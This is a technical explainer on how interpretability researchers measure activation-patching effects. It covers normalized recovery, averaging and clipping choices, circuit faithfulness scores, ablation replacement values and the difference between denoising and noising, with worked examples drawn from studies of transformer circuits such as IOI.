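A recovery above 100% means the patched run scored higher than the clean run, which can happen when a patch restores helpful components but not harmful ones. Suppose the helpful heads add 6 to the logit difference in the clean run and the harmful heads subtract 2, for a total of 4. In the corrupted run, the helpful heads subtract 4 and the harmful heads have no effect, for a total of −4. Restoring only the helpful heads raises the logit difference from −4 to 6, a recovery of 10/8, or 125%.

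Recoveries for different components need not add up to 100%. For example, if the residual stream at the last token carries the whole answer at both layer 10 and layer 11, patching either layer alone recovers all of the behaviour.

Marín (2026), in *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers*, found recovery values on both sides of the range. Marín appended a correct or an incorrect one-token answer to each of 300 questions, then patched the residual stream from the correct run into the incorrect run, one layer at a time. Marín interprets negative recovery as interference, meaning that the patched state pushes the correct token's logit further from its clean value. Average recovery was close to zero in LLaMA-2 13B. In Mistral 7B, it was 0.32 on questions that required a specialist rule, but the standard deviation was 0.96, so many individual values were probably negative.

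In a third model, StableLM-2 1.6B, average recovery was about 1 at every depth and reached 1.38 on one group of questions. Marín argues that a valid recovery cannot exceed 1, attributes the result to a misaligned layer index in the code, and excludes the model. A valid patch can give a recovery above 1, as the example with harmful heads shows, but in this experiment the two runs differ only in their last token. Replacing the entire residual stream at that token should therefore reproduce the correct run and give a recovery of exactly 1 at every layer. If the patches were made as described, the values near zero in the other two models need an explanation as much as the 1.38 does.

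### Averaging before or after dividing

A study with many prompts can divide first and then average, or average first and then divide. Suppose a researcher patches one component on three prompts:

| Prompt | Clean–corrupted gap | Gain from the patch | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 2 | 50% |
| B | 3 | 1.5 | 50% |
| C | 0.2 | 0.4 | 200% |

These results support four different headlines:

| Summary | Calculation | Result |
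|---|---|---|
| Mean of the ratios | (50% + 50% + 200%) / 3 | 100% |
| Ratio of the means | (2 + 1.5 + 0.4) / (4 + 3 + 0.2) | 54% |
| Mean of the ratios, each clipped to 0–100% | (50% + 50% + 100%) / 3 | 67% |
| Median of the ratios | Middle value | 50% |

The patch had its smallest effect on prompt C, but that prompt's ratio makes up two thirds of the total when the ratios are averaged, because its gap is so small. The ratio of the means weights each prompt in proportion to its gap, so prompt C has a weight of 3% instead of a third.

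Small gaps make the mean of the ratios unstable. If the gap on prompt C were 0.02 instead of 0.2, the mean of the ratios would rise from 100% to 700%, while the ratio of the means would rise only from 54% to 56%. If the gap were −0.2, because the model scored higher on the corrupted prompt than on the clean one, the same gain of 0.4 would count as −200%. The mean of the ratios would then be −33%, although the patch raised the score on all three prompts.

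The order of averaging can also reverse a ranking. Suppose one head gains 2, 1.5 and 0 on these prompts, and another gains 0.4, 0.3 and 0.4. The first head ranks higher by the ratio of the means (49% to 15%), but the second ranks higher by the mean of the ratios (73% to 33%).

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found that the IOI circuit scored substantially higher when they averaged the per-prompt percentages than when they divided one average by the other. A few prompts scored in the tens of thousands of percent.

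In *Where Does Authorship Signal Emerge in Encoder-Based Language Models?*, Kulumba, Vimont and colleagues (2026) patched models that judge whether two passages have the same author. One model's scores were so close together that dividing by the gap between them turned tiny changes into enormous percentages. Their main measure is instead the fraction of cases in which the patched model still ranks the same-author passage above the other one. This avoids dividing by a small gap but, like accuracy, doesn't register changes that leave the ranking intact.

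Some published studies average before dividing, and others divide before averaging. *A Implies B* (2024), which examines how language models solve short logic problems, averages the logit differences over its prompts (60 in most experiments) and then divides. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) also averages first, and its denominator is the average gain from a much larger reference patch. To estimate uncertainty, the study repeatedly resamples its prompts and recalculates both averages. The denominator was positive in every resample. This check matters because a ratio becomes meaningless as its denominator approaches zero.

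By contrast, *Introspecting Alignment Shifts* and *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* average individual ratios. This is less risky in the second study because its gaps average at least 10 logits, though a few could still be small.

The ratio of the means and the mean of the ratios estimate different quantities. The ratio of the means is the share of the total gap that the patch recovers across the dataset. It is usually the safer main figure to report, but prompts with large gaps can dominate it. For two prompts with gaps of 9 and 1 and gains of 9 and 0, it is 90%, although the patch recovered nothing on the second prompt. The mean of the ratios gives every prompt equal weight, which suits a claim about the average prompt as long as no gap is close to zero. The median of the ratios is robust to a few small gaps, and a large difference between it and the ratio of the means is a reason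 to look at the individual prompts.

### What clipping hides

Asiaee clips each prompt's recovery to between 0 and 1 before averaging, which gives the bounded scores that the paper's confidence intervals require. Clipping also limits how much a small gap can distort the average, as it did for prompt C. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* uses a similar ratio but explicitly leaves it unclipped.

Clipping removes information at both ends of the range. A component with a recovery of −30% on every prompt gets a clipped score of 0, the same as a component that does nothing. A component with a recovery of 50% on half of the prompts and −50% on the other half averages 0 before clipping and 25% after. Clipping biases scores upward for components whose true average is near zero, because it sets negative values to 0 and keeps the positive ones.

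Clipping at 100%, by contrast, biases the average downward. A component that recovers 180% on half of the prompts and 20% on the rest has an average of 100% and a clipped average of 60%. The clipped average is arguably more informative here, since the patch doesn't come close to the clean score on any prompt. But a reader who sees only 60% can't distinguish this component from one that recovers 60% on every prompt.

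A study that clips values to the range 0 to 1 should report the fraction of prompts clipped at each end. Clipping hardly matters if 2% of the values were below 0 and 1% were above 1, but if 40% were below 0, the clipped average mostly describes the prompts on which the component helped.

### Faithfulness scores for whole circuits

Researchers use the same kind of ratio to measure a circuit's faithfulness, which is how much of the full model's behaviour remains when they ablate everything else:

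*f* = [*m*(circuit) − *m*(empty)] / [*m*(full model) − *m*(empty)].

Here *m* is usually the logit difference, and the empty circuit is the model with all its components ablated. The empty circuit corresponds to the corrupted run, and the full model corresponds to the clean run.

Some studies don't subtract the empty-circuit baseline, so a score of zero no longer corresponds to the empty circuit. *A Implies B* tests a circuit of 13 heads in Gemma-2-9B by dividing the circuit's average logit difference by the full model's. The whole circuit scores 0.94 and the empty one scores −1.0, because without the circuit the model gives a much higher logit to the answer to a different prompt. Without the heads that process the stated facts, the circuit scores 0.17, and the paper describes what is left as almost trivial. Subtracting the baseline and rescaling so that the full model scores 1 changes these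 three scores to 0.97, 0 and 0.585, so the reduced circuit recovers more than half of the difference between the empty circuit and the full model.

Faithfulness also depends on the size of the circuit. Researchers typically rank a model's connections (edges) by importance and keep the highest-ranked ones until the circuit reaches a chosen faithfulness score. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) compares IOI circuits from a standard and an adversarially trained version of a model, and finds that which scores are chosen affects whether the circuits differ in size. The two versions needed equally large circuits to reach 85% faithfulness, but the adversarially trained one needed substantially fewer edges to reach 90% or 95%.

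To avoid relying on a single threshold, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, score each method of finding circuits across many sizes. MIB, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, covers four tasks and several language models. For each method, it builds circuits at ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the model's edges, and plots faithfulness against size. It then summarizes the curve in two ways:

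- The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve. Higher is better, so a circuit that exceeds the full model improves the score.
- The integrated circuit–model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and the line at *f* = 1. Zero is best, so exceeding the full model makes the score worse.

CPR and CMD can rank methods differently, as a simplified example with three circuit sizes shows. Suppose one method has a faithfulness of 0 with no edges, 0.8 with half of them and 1 with all of them. If we join these points with straight lines, the area under the lines gives a CPR of 0.65. Doing the same with each point's distance from 1 gives a CMD of 0.35. A second method scores 0, 1.4 and 1 at the same sizes, which gives a CPR of 0.95 and a CMD of 0.45. The second method therefore ranks higher on CPR, where larger values are better, but lower on CMD, where smaller values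 are better.

The appropriate score depends on the claim. CPR suits a search for components that help the model perform a task, while CMD suits a claim to explain everything the model does on the task, including whatever lowers its performance. MIB separates them because earlier studies had used "faithfulness" for both goals, and sometimes searched for components with one goal in mind but scored the result by the other.

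The areas also weight large circuits much more heavily than small ones. The interval from 50% to 100% of edges takes up half of the horizontal axis, while all sizes below 1% take up only a hundredth. A method that recovers nothing until it includes the whole model gets a CMD of 0.75, which is what random circuits score on IOI in GPT-2 small. Several good methods score 0.02 or 0.03 there. Such low scores show that moderately large circuits match the model well, but they are weak evidence about circuits with under 1% of the edges, which are the easiest for people to interpret. The full curve is more useful for judging those small circuits.

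Outside the benchmark, studies differ on how to treat a circuit that scores higher than the full model. *The Validation Gap* (2025), on how models compute and check arithmetic, treats any excess as a mismatch. Its search adds edges 20 at a time and stops only when faithfulness is between 99% and 101%. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports faithfulness of 3.48 and 0.20 for two circuits that handle two types of garden-path sentence, whose opening words suggest the wrong grammatical structure. A score of 3.48 shows that the circuit contains components that push strongly toward one reading, but it is poor evidence that the circuit reproduces the model's balance between the two readings.

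Scores above 1 often arise when a circuit leaves out components that lower performance. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) tries to prevent this by ranking edges by the absolute size of their effect, so that its circuits include edges that lower performance as well as edges that raise it. The paper cautions that even a score near 1 doesn't prove that a circuit is complete, because prompts on which the circuit exceeds the model can cancel out prompts on which it falls short.

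### Leaving out prompts the model gets wrong

Many studies keep only the prompts that the model answers correctly, as Meng and colleagues did with their 1,000 facts. MIB does so in a separate part of the benchmark, which tests whether researchers can locate a particular variable, such as the carried digit in an addition. There it discards every example where the model gets either the original or the altered prompt wrong.

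Filtering out prompts the model gets wrong makes sense because they contain no successful behaviour to recover. A wrong answer also tends to mean a small or negative gap, so filtering removes many of the unstable ratios. It does not remove all of them, however. Kulumba and colleagues patched only cases that the model ranked correctly, which guarantees a positive gap but not a large one.

Filtering out prompts the model gets wrong also changes the result. Suppose the clean score is 4 on eight prompts and −1 on two others, which the model gets wrong, and the corrupted score is −4 on all ten. The gaps are then 8 and 3. If a patch gains 3 logits on every prompt, removing the two wrong prompts lowers the ratio of the means from 43% to 37.5% and the mean of the ratios from 50% to 37.5%. Both fall because the removed prompts have smaller gaps, while the raw gain stays at 3 logits.

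The filtered figure covers only prompts on which the model succeeds, which can exclude a large part of a task. Llama-3.1 8B answers 69% of MIB's IOI prompts correctly, so a filter on the original prompts alone would discard nearly a third of them. Filtering can also leave different models with different prompts. In the hardest of the three sets used by Kulumba and colleagues, where the two groups of authors overlapped, 28 of 50 cases remained for one model and 33 for another. Comparing those models is cleaner on the cases that both ranked correctly.

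Filtering out the prompts a model gets wrong can hide a circuit's failure to reproduce the model's errors. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) tested four IOI circuits in GPT-2 small, including the original 26-head circuit, by replacing everything outside each circuit with average activations. Faithfulness ranged from 0.956 to 1.486. The circuits agreed with the model on 97.3% to 99.5% of the prompts where it preferred the correct name, but on only 11.4% to 41.7% of those where it preferred the wrong one. Because the choice was between two names, a circuit that disagreed with the model's wrong answer gave the correct one.

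GPT-2 small made only 884 such errors on 100,000 prompts, so they barely affect an average. Part of the difference could arise because models tend to make errors when two answers have nearly equal scores, and a slight change can then alter which one ranks higher. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared errors with correct answers where the scores were equally close. This reduced several of the differences on other tasks, but on IOI the circuits still reproduced the errors less often than the correct answers.

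Zhang and colleagues also searched for heads missing from the original circuit. Restoring selected heads at particular token positions raised the circuit's agreement on errors from 14.2% to 75.1% on new prompts, while agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points. The errors therefore depend on identifiable parts of the network that the original circuit omits. They recommend reporting agreement separately for prompts the model gets right and prompts it gets wrong. For normalized recovery, the equivalent is to publish the filtered result with the number of discarded prompts and the raw effect on them.

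### When to report the raw effect as well

If a study compares components of one model on one set of prompts and divides each component's average effect by the average total effect, all the components share a denominator. Normalization then makes the effects easier to read without changing their order or relative sizes. The raw effect is needed when the denominator differs between the things compared.

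The difference between the raw effect and the share recovered is clearest when comparing models. Suppose a patch recovers 2 logits of an 8-logit gap in one model and 1 logit of a 2-logit gap in another. The raw effect is twice as large in the first model, but the share recovered is twice as large in the second (50% against 25%). The raw effect measures how strongly the component moves the output, while the share measures how much of the behaviour depends on it.

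The same issue arises when researchers follow one model through training. If a head always contributes 1 logit while the gap grows from 2 to 8 logits, its recovery falls from 50% to 12.5%. A chart of recovery alone would suggest that the head was losing its function, when other components had begun to contribute more. A new set of corrupted prompts can also change the gap, and therefore the recovery, without changing the patch's raw gain.

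Raw effects are also essential when gaps are small. On prompt C, a recovery of 200% amounted to only 0.4 logits. Kulumba and colleagues report the average absolute change in score at each layer alongside their ranking measure, which shows how strongly the output responds. An absolute change has no sign, so a signed average is better for telling helpful effects from harmful ones.

Reporting the mean gain, the mean gap and their ratio is usually enough. "The patch gained 1.3 logits of a 2.4-logit gap, or 54%" takes hardly more space than the percentage alone, and it lets readers compare the result with studies that normalize differently. If some gaps are near zero or negative, the study should also report how many, because no single average shows this.

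## How the replacement activation and the direction of patching change the effect

Both the raw gain and the share recovered depend on the replacement activation and on which run receives it. In the Eiffel Tower example, the patch put an activation from the Eiffel Tower prompt into the Colosseum run. Writing zeros into the Eiffel Tower run would also test the component, but it would remove different information and leave the rest of the network in a different state. These choices can change which components look important, and occasionally whether a component looks helpful or harmful.

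### What each replacement removes

Zero ablation replaces an activation with zeros, and mean ablation replaces it with its average over a set of prompts. Resample ablation uses the activation from another prompt, which may be random or matched to the original. With Gaussian noise, the researcher instead adds random numbers to the input embeddings of the key tokens and runs the rest of the network on them to produce the corrupted run.

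Suppose the outputs of two heads add directly to the logit difference ("Paris" minus "Rome"). Head A adds 1.5 on the Eiffel Tower prompt, −1.5 on the Colosseum prompt, and 0.5 on average over a set of landmark prompts. Head B adds 2 on every prompt, perhaps because "Paris" is the more common word. The table shows how much the logit difference falls when a researcher overwrites each head's output in the Eiffel Tower run.

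| Replacement | Effect of head A | Effect of head B |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1.5 | 2 |
| Mean over landmark prompts | 1.0 | 0 |
| Activation from the Colosseum prompt | 3.0 | 0 |

Head B has a larger effect than head A under zero ablation but no effect under mean or resample ablation. Miller and colleagues explain that the latter two methods delete information that varies across the prompts and keep whatever is constant. This is an advantage if the claim is about how the model tells landmarks apart, but a drawback if it is about everything that makes the model answer "Paris".

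The Colosseum activation has twice the effect of zeros on head A because it removes evidence for "Paris" and adds equal evidence for "Rome". Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call the removal deletion and the addition spoofing. Spoofing also occurs when the new value conflicts with the rest of the network's activations, giving later layers a combination that did not occur in training. Zeros can cause this too, because zero is not inherently a neutral value for a component.

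With a matched prompt, the wording determines what the patch can detect. Heimersheim and Nanda list several ways to alter the IOI prompt "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", including these:

| Names in the altered prompt | What patching traces |
|---|---|
| John and Mary … Mary | The indirect object's name and position |
| Mary and John … Mary | The indirect object's name, but not its position |
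| John and Mary … Alice | The fact that a name occurs twice |
| Alice and Bob … Charlie | All the relevant components |

They advise small alterations for exploring a model, because these narrow down what each component tracks, and broad ones for confirming a complete circuit.

### Noise compared with a swapped name

Zhang and Nanda compared Gaussian noise with token replacement, which swaps the key words for similar ones of equal length. Their noise had three times the standard deviation of the token vectors. In GPT-2 XL, they restored the MLP outputs at the last token of the subject to find the layers with the largest effects on factual recall. With noise, as in the original experiment by Meng and colleagues, the effects peaked clearly around layer 16, but the peak was hardly noticeable with token replacement. Across the window sizes they tried, the peak was two to five times higher with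 noise, and a gap remained whether they measured probability or logit difference.

On some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, however, token replacement gave more concentrated effects than noise, so Zhang and Nanda do not claim that the peak in factual recall is an illusion. Their result shows that the evidence for a few decisive layers depends heavily on how the researcher corrupts the prompt.

In IOI, the two corruptions led to different lists of important heads on every metric, as the earlier table of detected heads shows. With noise, head 0.10 had a negative effect when measured by probability or KL divergence, although earlier work had found that this head helps with the task. On a clean prompt, 0.10 attends from the second mention of the subject to the first and signals the repetition. Noise largely removes this attention pattern, probably because 0.10 is in the first layer and reads the noisy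 vectors directly.

Zhang and Nanda then examined the name mover heads, which copy the answer to the output. On clean prompts, these heads gave the indirect object 58% of their attention on average. Swapping the two names exchanged their roles but preserved this pattern. Adding noise reduced the indirect object's share to 26%, with 21% going to the subject, so the noise had disrupted the copying mechanism as well as removing information about which name to copy.

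The damage from noise also limited what a patch could repair. The S-inhibition heads steer the name movers away from the repeated name. When Zhang and Nanda restored these heads' values after a name swap, the normalized recovery was essentially complete, at 1.04. After noise, the same patch recovered only 0.49. A researcher who used noise would conclude that the S-inhibition heads carry about half of the relevant signal, but some of the shortfall comes from damage that the noise caused later in the model.

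Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative. It comes from one small model and one task, and they tested only denoising. Researchers must also choose the amplitude of the noise, which Méloux and colleagues later varied systematically. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that with slightly weaker noise than Meng and colleagues used, the model can recover the right answer by itself.

### Six choices behind one faithfulness score

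Miller and colleagues studied the same problem for whole circuits. They identified six choices that define an ablation and found that seven well-known studies each used a different combination.

| Choice | Options | Wang and colleagues' test of the IOI circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of the network | Layers, heads and MLPs, neurons, learned features | Heads |
| What to ablate | Whole components, single connections (edges), complete paths | Whole components |
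| Replacement value | Zero, mean, noise, another prompt | Mean |
| Token positions | All, or only those the circuit specifies | Specified positions |
| Direction | Damage a clean run, or restore a corrupted one | Damage a clean run |
| Which set | The circuit, or everything outside it | Everything outside it |

Under the choices in the last column, the circuit kept 87% of the full model's logit difference. Miller and colleagues changed several of these choices while holding the circuit fixed:

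- Ablating edges instead of whole components gave substantially higher scores.
- Replacing means with activations from individual prompts about unrelated people gave lower scores. The drop was clear when they ablated whole components (p = 0.00001) but not statistically significant for edges.
- Ablating at every token position gave consistently lower scores than respecting the positions that the circuit specifies.
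- Computing the mean activations from more prompts steadily raised the score, so even "mean ablation" is an incomplete description without the size and source of the dataset.

Some combinations gave scores above 100%. Others gave scores below 0%, which would mean that the circuit preferred the wrong name. Miller and colleagues say that such scores would have given Wang and colleagues much less confidence in the circuit and might have led them to include different edges. Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections at particular positions, so the edge-level test at specified positions matches their claim most closely. The median score on that test was well over 100%, whereas the 87% came from a coarser test.

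Miller and colleagues argue that no true circuit exists until the researcher chooses an ablation, so researchers can't settle the matter by finding the method that identifies the true circuit. They demonstrate this with Tracr models, tiny transformers that a compiler builds from a written program, so researchers know exactly how they work. One of these models computes, at each position in a text, the proportion of characters so far that are "x". This requires the position of each character, which one edge in the model carries.

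The edge carries position information, which is the same in every prompt of a given length. Replacing the edge's activation with one from another prompt of that length leaves this information intact, so the edge appears useless, whereas replacing it with zeros removes the information and the model fails. An earlier study counted this edge as part of the correct circuit but searched with resample ablation, so its three search methods appeared to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues also used resample ablation to define the correct circuit, and had all three methods search over edges, each method recovered the circuit perfectly.

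They conclude that "the ablation partly determines the task". For IOI, they suggest zero ablation if the circuit should include whatever makes the model produce a name at all, and mean ablation if it should cover only the choice between names. The argument is strongest for constant information, as in the Tracr example, but not every discrepancy reflects a difference in task. For instance, the disrupted attention under Gaussian noise is better described as a side effect.

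*Circuit Condensation* (2026) found that the problem persists in newer models. It selects small circuits using activations from matched prompts. Under mean ablation, accuracy at completing Python documentation was 0.00 for one circuit in Gemma-3-1B and one in Llama-3.2-3B, but 0.92 for one in Llama-3.2-1B. Small circuits may be especially prone to this problem because testing them means ablating nearly everything else. The paper notes that circuits that still work with other replacement values generally keep most of the network.

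Statistical significance can also depend on the replacement activation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia language models. In one comparison, a small advantage was significant in every model under resample ablation (p ≤ 0.028). It was not significant under mean ablation and vanished or reversed under zero ablation.

### Denoising and noising measure different quantities

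Heimersheim and Nanda describe denoising as a test of whether a component is sufficient to restore a behaviour, and noising as a test of whether it is necessary to maintain it. The two agree only if the component's contribution does not depend on the rest of the network. Suppose the score is 4 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run, and everything relevant is in component A or component B. The effect of patching A then depends on how the two combine:

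| How A and B combine | Denoising A | Noising A | Noising minus denoising |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND: the score is 4 only if both are clean | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| OR: the score is 4 if either is clean | 4 | 0 | −4 |
| Sum: each clean component adds 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Two heads have an AND relationship when the later one needs the output of the earlier one, and an OR relationship when they can do the same job. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) treats every circuit as a combination of three relationships, including these two. It proves that noising cannot recover complete OR gates and denoising cannot recover complete AND gates, so recovering a complete circuit requires both methods.

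Real components fall between these extremes. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, measure where they fall, using definitions from causal mediation analysis. Let *a* be the clean prompt, *a*′ the corrupted prompt and *M* the component. *Y*(*a*, *M*(*a*′)) is the score when the model runs on the clean prompt but *M* has its corrupted value. The calculation needs four runs:

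| Run | Notation | Example score |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | *Y*(*a*) | 4 |
| Clean, with the component corrupted (noising) | *Y*(*a*, *M*(*a*′)) | 3.5 |
| Corrupted, with the component clean (denoising) | *Y*(*a*′, *M*(*a*)) | 2 |
| Corrupted | *Y*(*a*′) | 0 |

1. Denoising gives the pure indirect effect: *Y*(*a*′, *M*(*a*)) − *Y*(*a*′) = 2 − 0 = 2.
2. Noising gives the natural indirect effect: *Y*(*a*) − *Y*(*a*, *M*(*a*′)) = 4 − 3.5 = 0.5.
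3. Subtracting the pure effect from the natural effect gives the interaction effect: 0.5 − 2 = −1.5.

The same head on the same prompts therefore has an effect of either 2 or 0.5 logits, and both measurements are exact. The interaction of −1.5 means that the head contributes 1.5 logits less when the rest of the model is in its clean state, as in an OR relationship. A reader given only the 0.5 might dismiss a head that can restore half of the behaviour by itself.

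The term "natural indirect effect" can also confuse readers because its meaning depends on the convention. Vig and colleagues followed an older one, in which it refers to the quantity in step 1. A study that uses the term should therefore give the formula or the direction of patching.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues also prove that the size of the interaction is the product of three things: how much the component's output changes between the two prompts, how much the rest of the residual stream changes at that point, and how nonlinearly the later layers combine the two. If the score is a linear function of the residual stream, the interaction is zero.

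A simple formula reproduces the example. Let *m* be the state of the component and *b* the state of everything else, each 0 when corrupted and 1 when clean, and let

*Y* = 2*m* + 3.5*b* − 1.5*mb*.

The last term is the interaction. If a milder corruption moved *m* and *b* only half as far, from 0 to 0.5, denoising would give 1 and noising 0.625. The interaction would shrink to −0.375, a quarter of its former size, while the pure effect would only halve. The two directions should therefore agree better when the prompts are closely matched. They should also agree better for components near the output, because few later layers can make those components' effects nonlinear. The three circuit heads in the last layer of GPT-2 small fit this prediction, with interactions no larger than about 0.02 logits.

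### How far the two rankings differ

Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked components by each effect and compared the two rankings using rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation was 0.996 for subject–verb agreement, so the direction of patching hardly changed the order there. It was 0.509 for IOI with three unrelated names in the corrupted prompt, and fell to 0.15 in GPT-2 medium.

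The effects of the individual IOI heads in GPT-2 small explain the 0.509. Each value is a head's average effect on the logit difference over 1,000 prompt pairs, with its rank among all 144 heads in brackets.

| Head | Role | Denoising | Noising | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | 2.58 (1) | 0.29 (12) | −2.28 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | 1.09 (2) | −0.47 (142) | −1.56 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.02 (133) | 1.21 (1) | 1.24 |
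| 5.5 | Induction: helps detect the repeated name | 0.02 (19) | 1.08 (2) | 1.06 |
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −1.61 (144) | −1.25 (144) | 0.37 |

Head 9.6 is the second most helpful head in the model when measured by denoising and the third most harmful when measured by noising. The 95% confidence intervals for both effects exclude zero, so a larger sample would not reconcile the two results.

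The S-inhibition and induction heads show the opposite pattern because they identify which name to avoid but do not supply the answer. Suppose the clean prompt names Mary and John, and the corrupted prompt names Alice, Bob and Charlie. Restoring the clean signal in the corrupted run steers the name movers to the position where "Mary" stood, which now holds an unrelated name. The score compares only "Mary" with "John", so it barely changes. Corrupting the same signal in the clean run makes the name movers copy the wrong name, and the score falls sharply.

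Because the effect is sensitive to the corrupted prompt, low interaction is an imperfect goal. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues used token replacement instead of three unrelated names, interactions almost disappeared and the two rankings nearly matched. But all four induction heads in the circuit, including 5.5, then dropped out of the top 26 in the noising ranking. Zhang and Nanda detected 5.5 after replacing only the second mention of the subject, so the result probably depends on which names the researcher replaces.

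### Why single effects do not add up

Because components interact, their separate effects also need not add up to the effect of patching them together. In the greater-than task, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that ablating the second MLP of GPT-2 small lowered the score by 0.374 and ablating the third lowered it by 0.517, a total of 0.891. Ablating both together lowered it by 1.107. Each MLP partly compensates for the loss of the other, so adding their separate effects understates their joint effect by 0.216.

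Zhang and Nanda found a similar discrepancy in factual recall. When they restored neighbouring MLP layers together, the peak effect was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as the peak from summing the layers' individual effects, for windows of 3, 5 and 10 layers respectively. A joint patch may block corrupted information that would otherwise re-enter between the layers, or the layers may perform a step that none can complete alone. In either case, a sharp peak from a ten-layer window is evidence about the window as a whole rather than the layer at its centre.

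The same problem appears outside language models. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026) studies models trained on data from individual cells. In 10 of 16 comparisons, the gap between the total effect and the sum of single-component effects was too large for sampling error to explain. The median lower bound on that gap was 72.5% of the total effect.

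Redundancy is one reason. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) argues that methods which change one component at a time systematically miss causes when several are each sufficient. It connects this to a long-standing problem in philosophy, that removing either of two sufficient causes leaves the outcome unchanged. The paper distinguishes redundant causes that act simultaneously from those where one acts only if the other fails. Wang and colleagues had found apparent cases of the second kind in IOI and called the components involved backup name movers.

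Heimersheim and Nanda cite evidence that backup components replace about 70% of a lost contribution, so about 30% of the loss is visible. The visible share is smaller in the IOI results, where head 9.9 adds 2.58 logits to a corrupted run but removing it from the clean run subtracts only 0.29, or 11% as much.

To find out where the rest goes, Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated all three name movers and measured how the effects of other heads changed.

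| Head | Role | Noising effect in the intact model | Noising effect without the name movers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.10 | Backup name mover | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| 10.2 | Backup name mover | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| 11.2 | Backup name mover | −0.36 | 0.24 |
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −1.25 | 0.27 |

Only some of the backup heads behave like backups. Of the four that most resemble name movers, three have about the same effect whether or not the name movers are working. Head 10.2 becomes more important, and 11.2 switches from harmful to helpful. The largest change in the table is in 10.7, which normally pushes against the correct name. Much of the apparent compensation may therefore come from 10.7 no longer pushing against the correct name, and scoring each head in the intact model would not reveal this.

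*The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) takes a related approach to pairs of heads, separating synergy, an effect two heads produce only in combination, from redundancy, where one head can substitute for the other. In a ten-head version of the IOI circuit, synergy was strongest between induction and S-inhibition heads, and redundancy between induction heads and heads that detect duplicate names. Heads 10.0, 9.9 and 4.11 had almost no effect when patched individually but contributed noticeably in pairs.

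Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated attention heads by replacing their activations with those from prompts about unrelated people. Ablating the 26 heads in the IOI circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but ablating all 144 heads, including those 26, lowered it by only 3.68. Ablating all the heads had the smaller effect on 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs.

The other 118 heads explain this. Ablating them lowers the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is intact but raises it by 1.08 when the circuit is ablated, so they help in the first case and push toward the wrong name in the second. Counted as a drop, their effect goes from 1.44 to −1.08, so the interaction between the two groups is −2.52. The total drop is then 4.75 + 1.44 − 2.52 = 3.67, which matches the measured 3.68 apart from rounding. GPT-2 small normally favours the correct name by about 3.6 logits, so removing every head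 leaves almost no preference, while removing only the circuit leaves a preference for the wrong name. A drop of 4.75 therefore overstates how much of the model's normal preference comes from the circuit.

### Choosing a method, or reporting several

Researchers disagree about what to do when methods conflict. Zhang and Nanda recommend token replacement because the model could plausibly receive the altered prompt, and they recommend noise only when no suitable replacement of equal length exists. Heimersheim and Nanda also prefer matched prompts to zeros, means or noise. This preference gives studies a common standard and avoids some obvious damage to the network.

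Li and Janson also favour a single method, but theirs is optimal ablation, which replaces a component's activation with whichever constant does the least harm to the model's predictions on the task. Like zero or the mean, this constant contains no information about the particular prompt. If another replacement that also lacks this information does more harm, the excess must come from spoofing. On IOI, for the median head or MLP, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much harm as zeros, 33.0% as much as means and 17.7% as much as activations from random other prompts. Most of the effect measured with those three methods therefore came from spoofing rather than from lost information.

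The rankings differed less than the effect sizes. The rank correlation with the ranking from matched prompts was 0.590 for zeros, 0.825 for means, 0.828 for random prompts and 0.907 for optimal ablation. This makes zero ablation the weakest choice for IOI and optimal ablation a reasonable substitute when no matched prompt exists. But Li and Janson measure effects as distance from the full model's predictions, which, like KL divergence in noising, does not distinguish helpful components from harmful ones.

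An intervention can produce unnatural activations inside the network even when all the prompts are natural. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove this geometrically in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose a network's activations for some class always lie within a circle of radius 1 around the origin. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the origin and therefore outside the circle, although both source points are natural. Grant, Han and colleagues also measured such departures in three common intervention methods.

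Grant and colleagues consider a departure from normal activations harmless if it doesn't affect later layers, and harmful if it activates pathways that the network does not normally use. In the harmful case, an intervention can produce the predicted output through the wrong mechanism. Whether this matters depends on the claim being tested. Matched prompts reduce the risk, but researchers still need to check for it.

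Another response is to repeat the analysis with several replacement values. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, ablated circuits made of heads and MLPs in five models, first with zeros and then with means. The drops in accuracy from the two methods were highly correlated, and the paper's conclusions held under both. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) reports results for zeros, means and matched prompts side by side for Qwen2.5-32B. Mean-ablating the neurons most important to one type of task harmed performance on that type 1.9 to 20.7 times as much as on other types.

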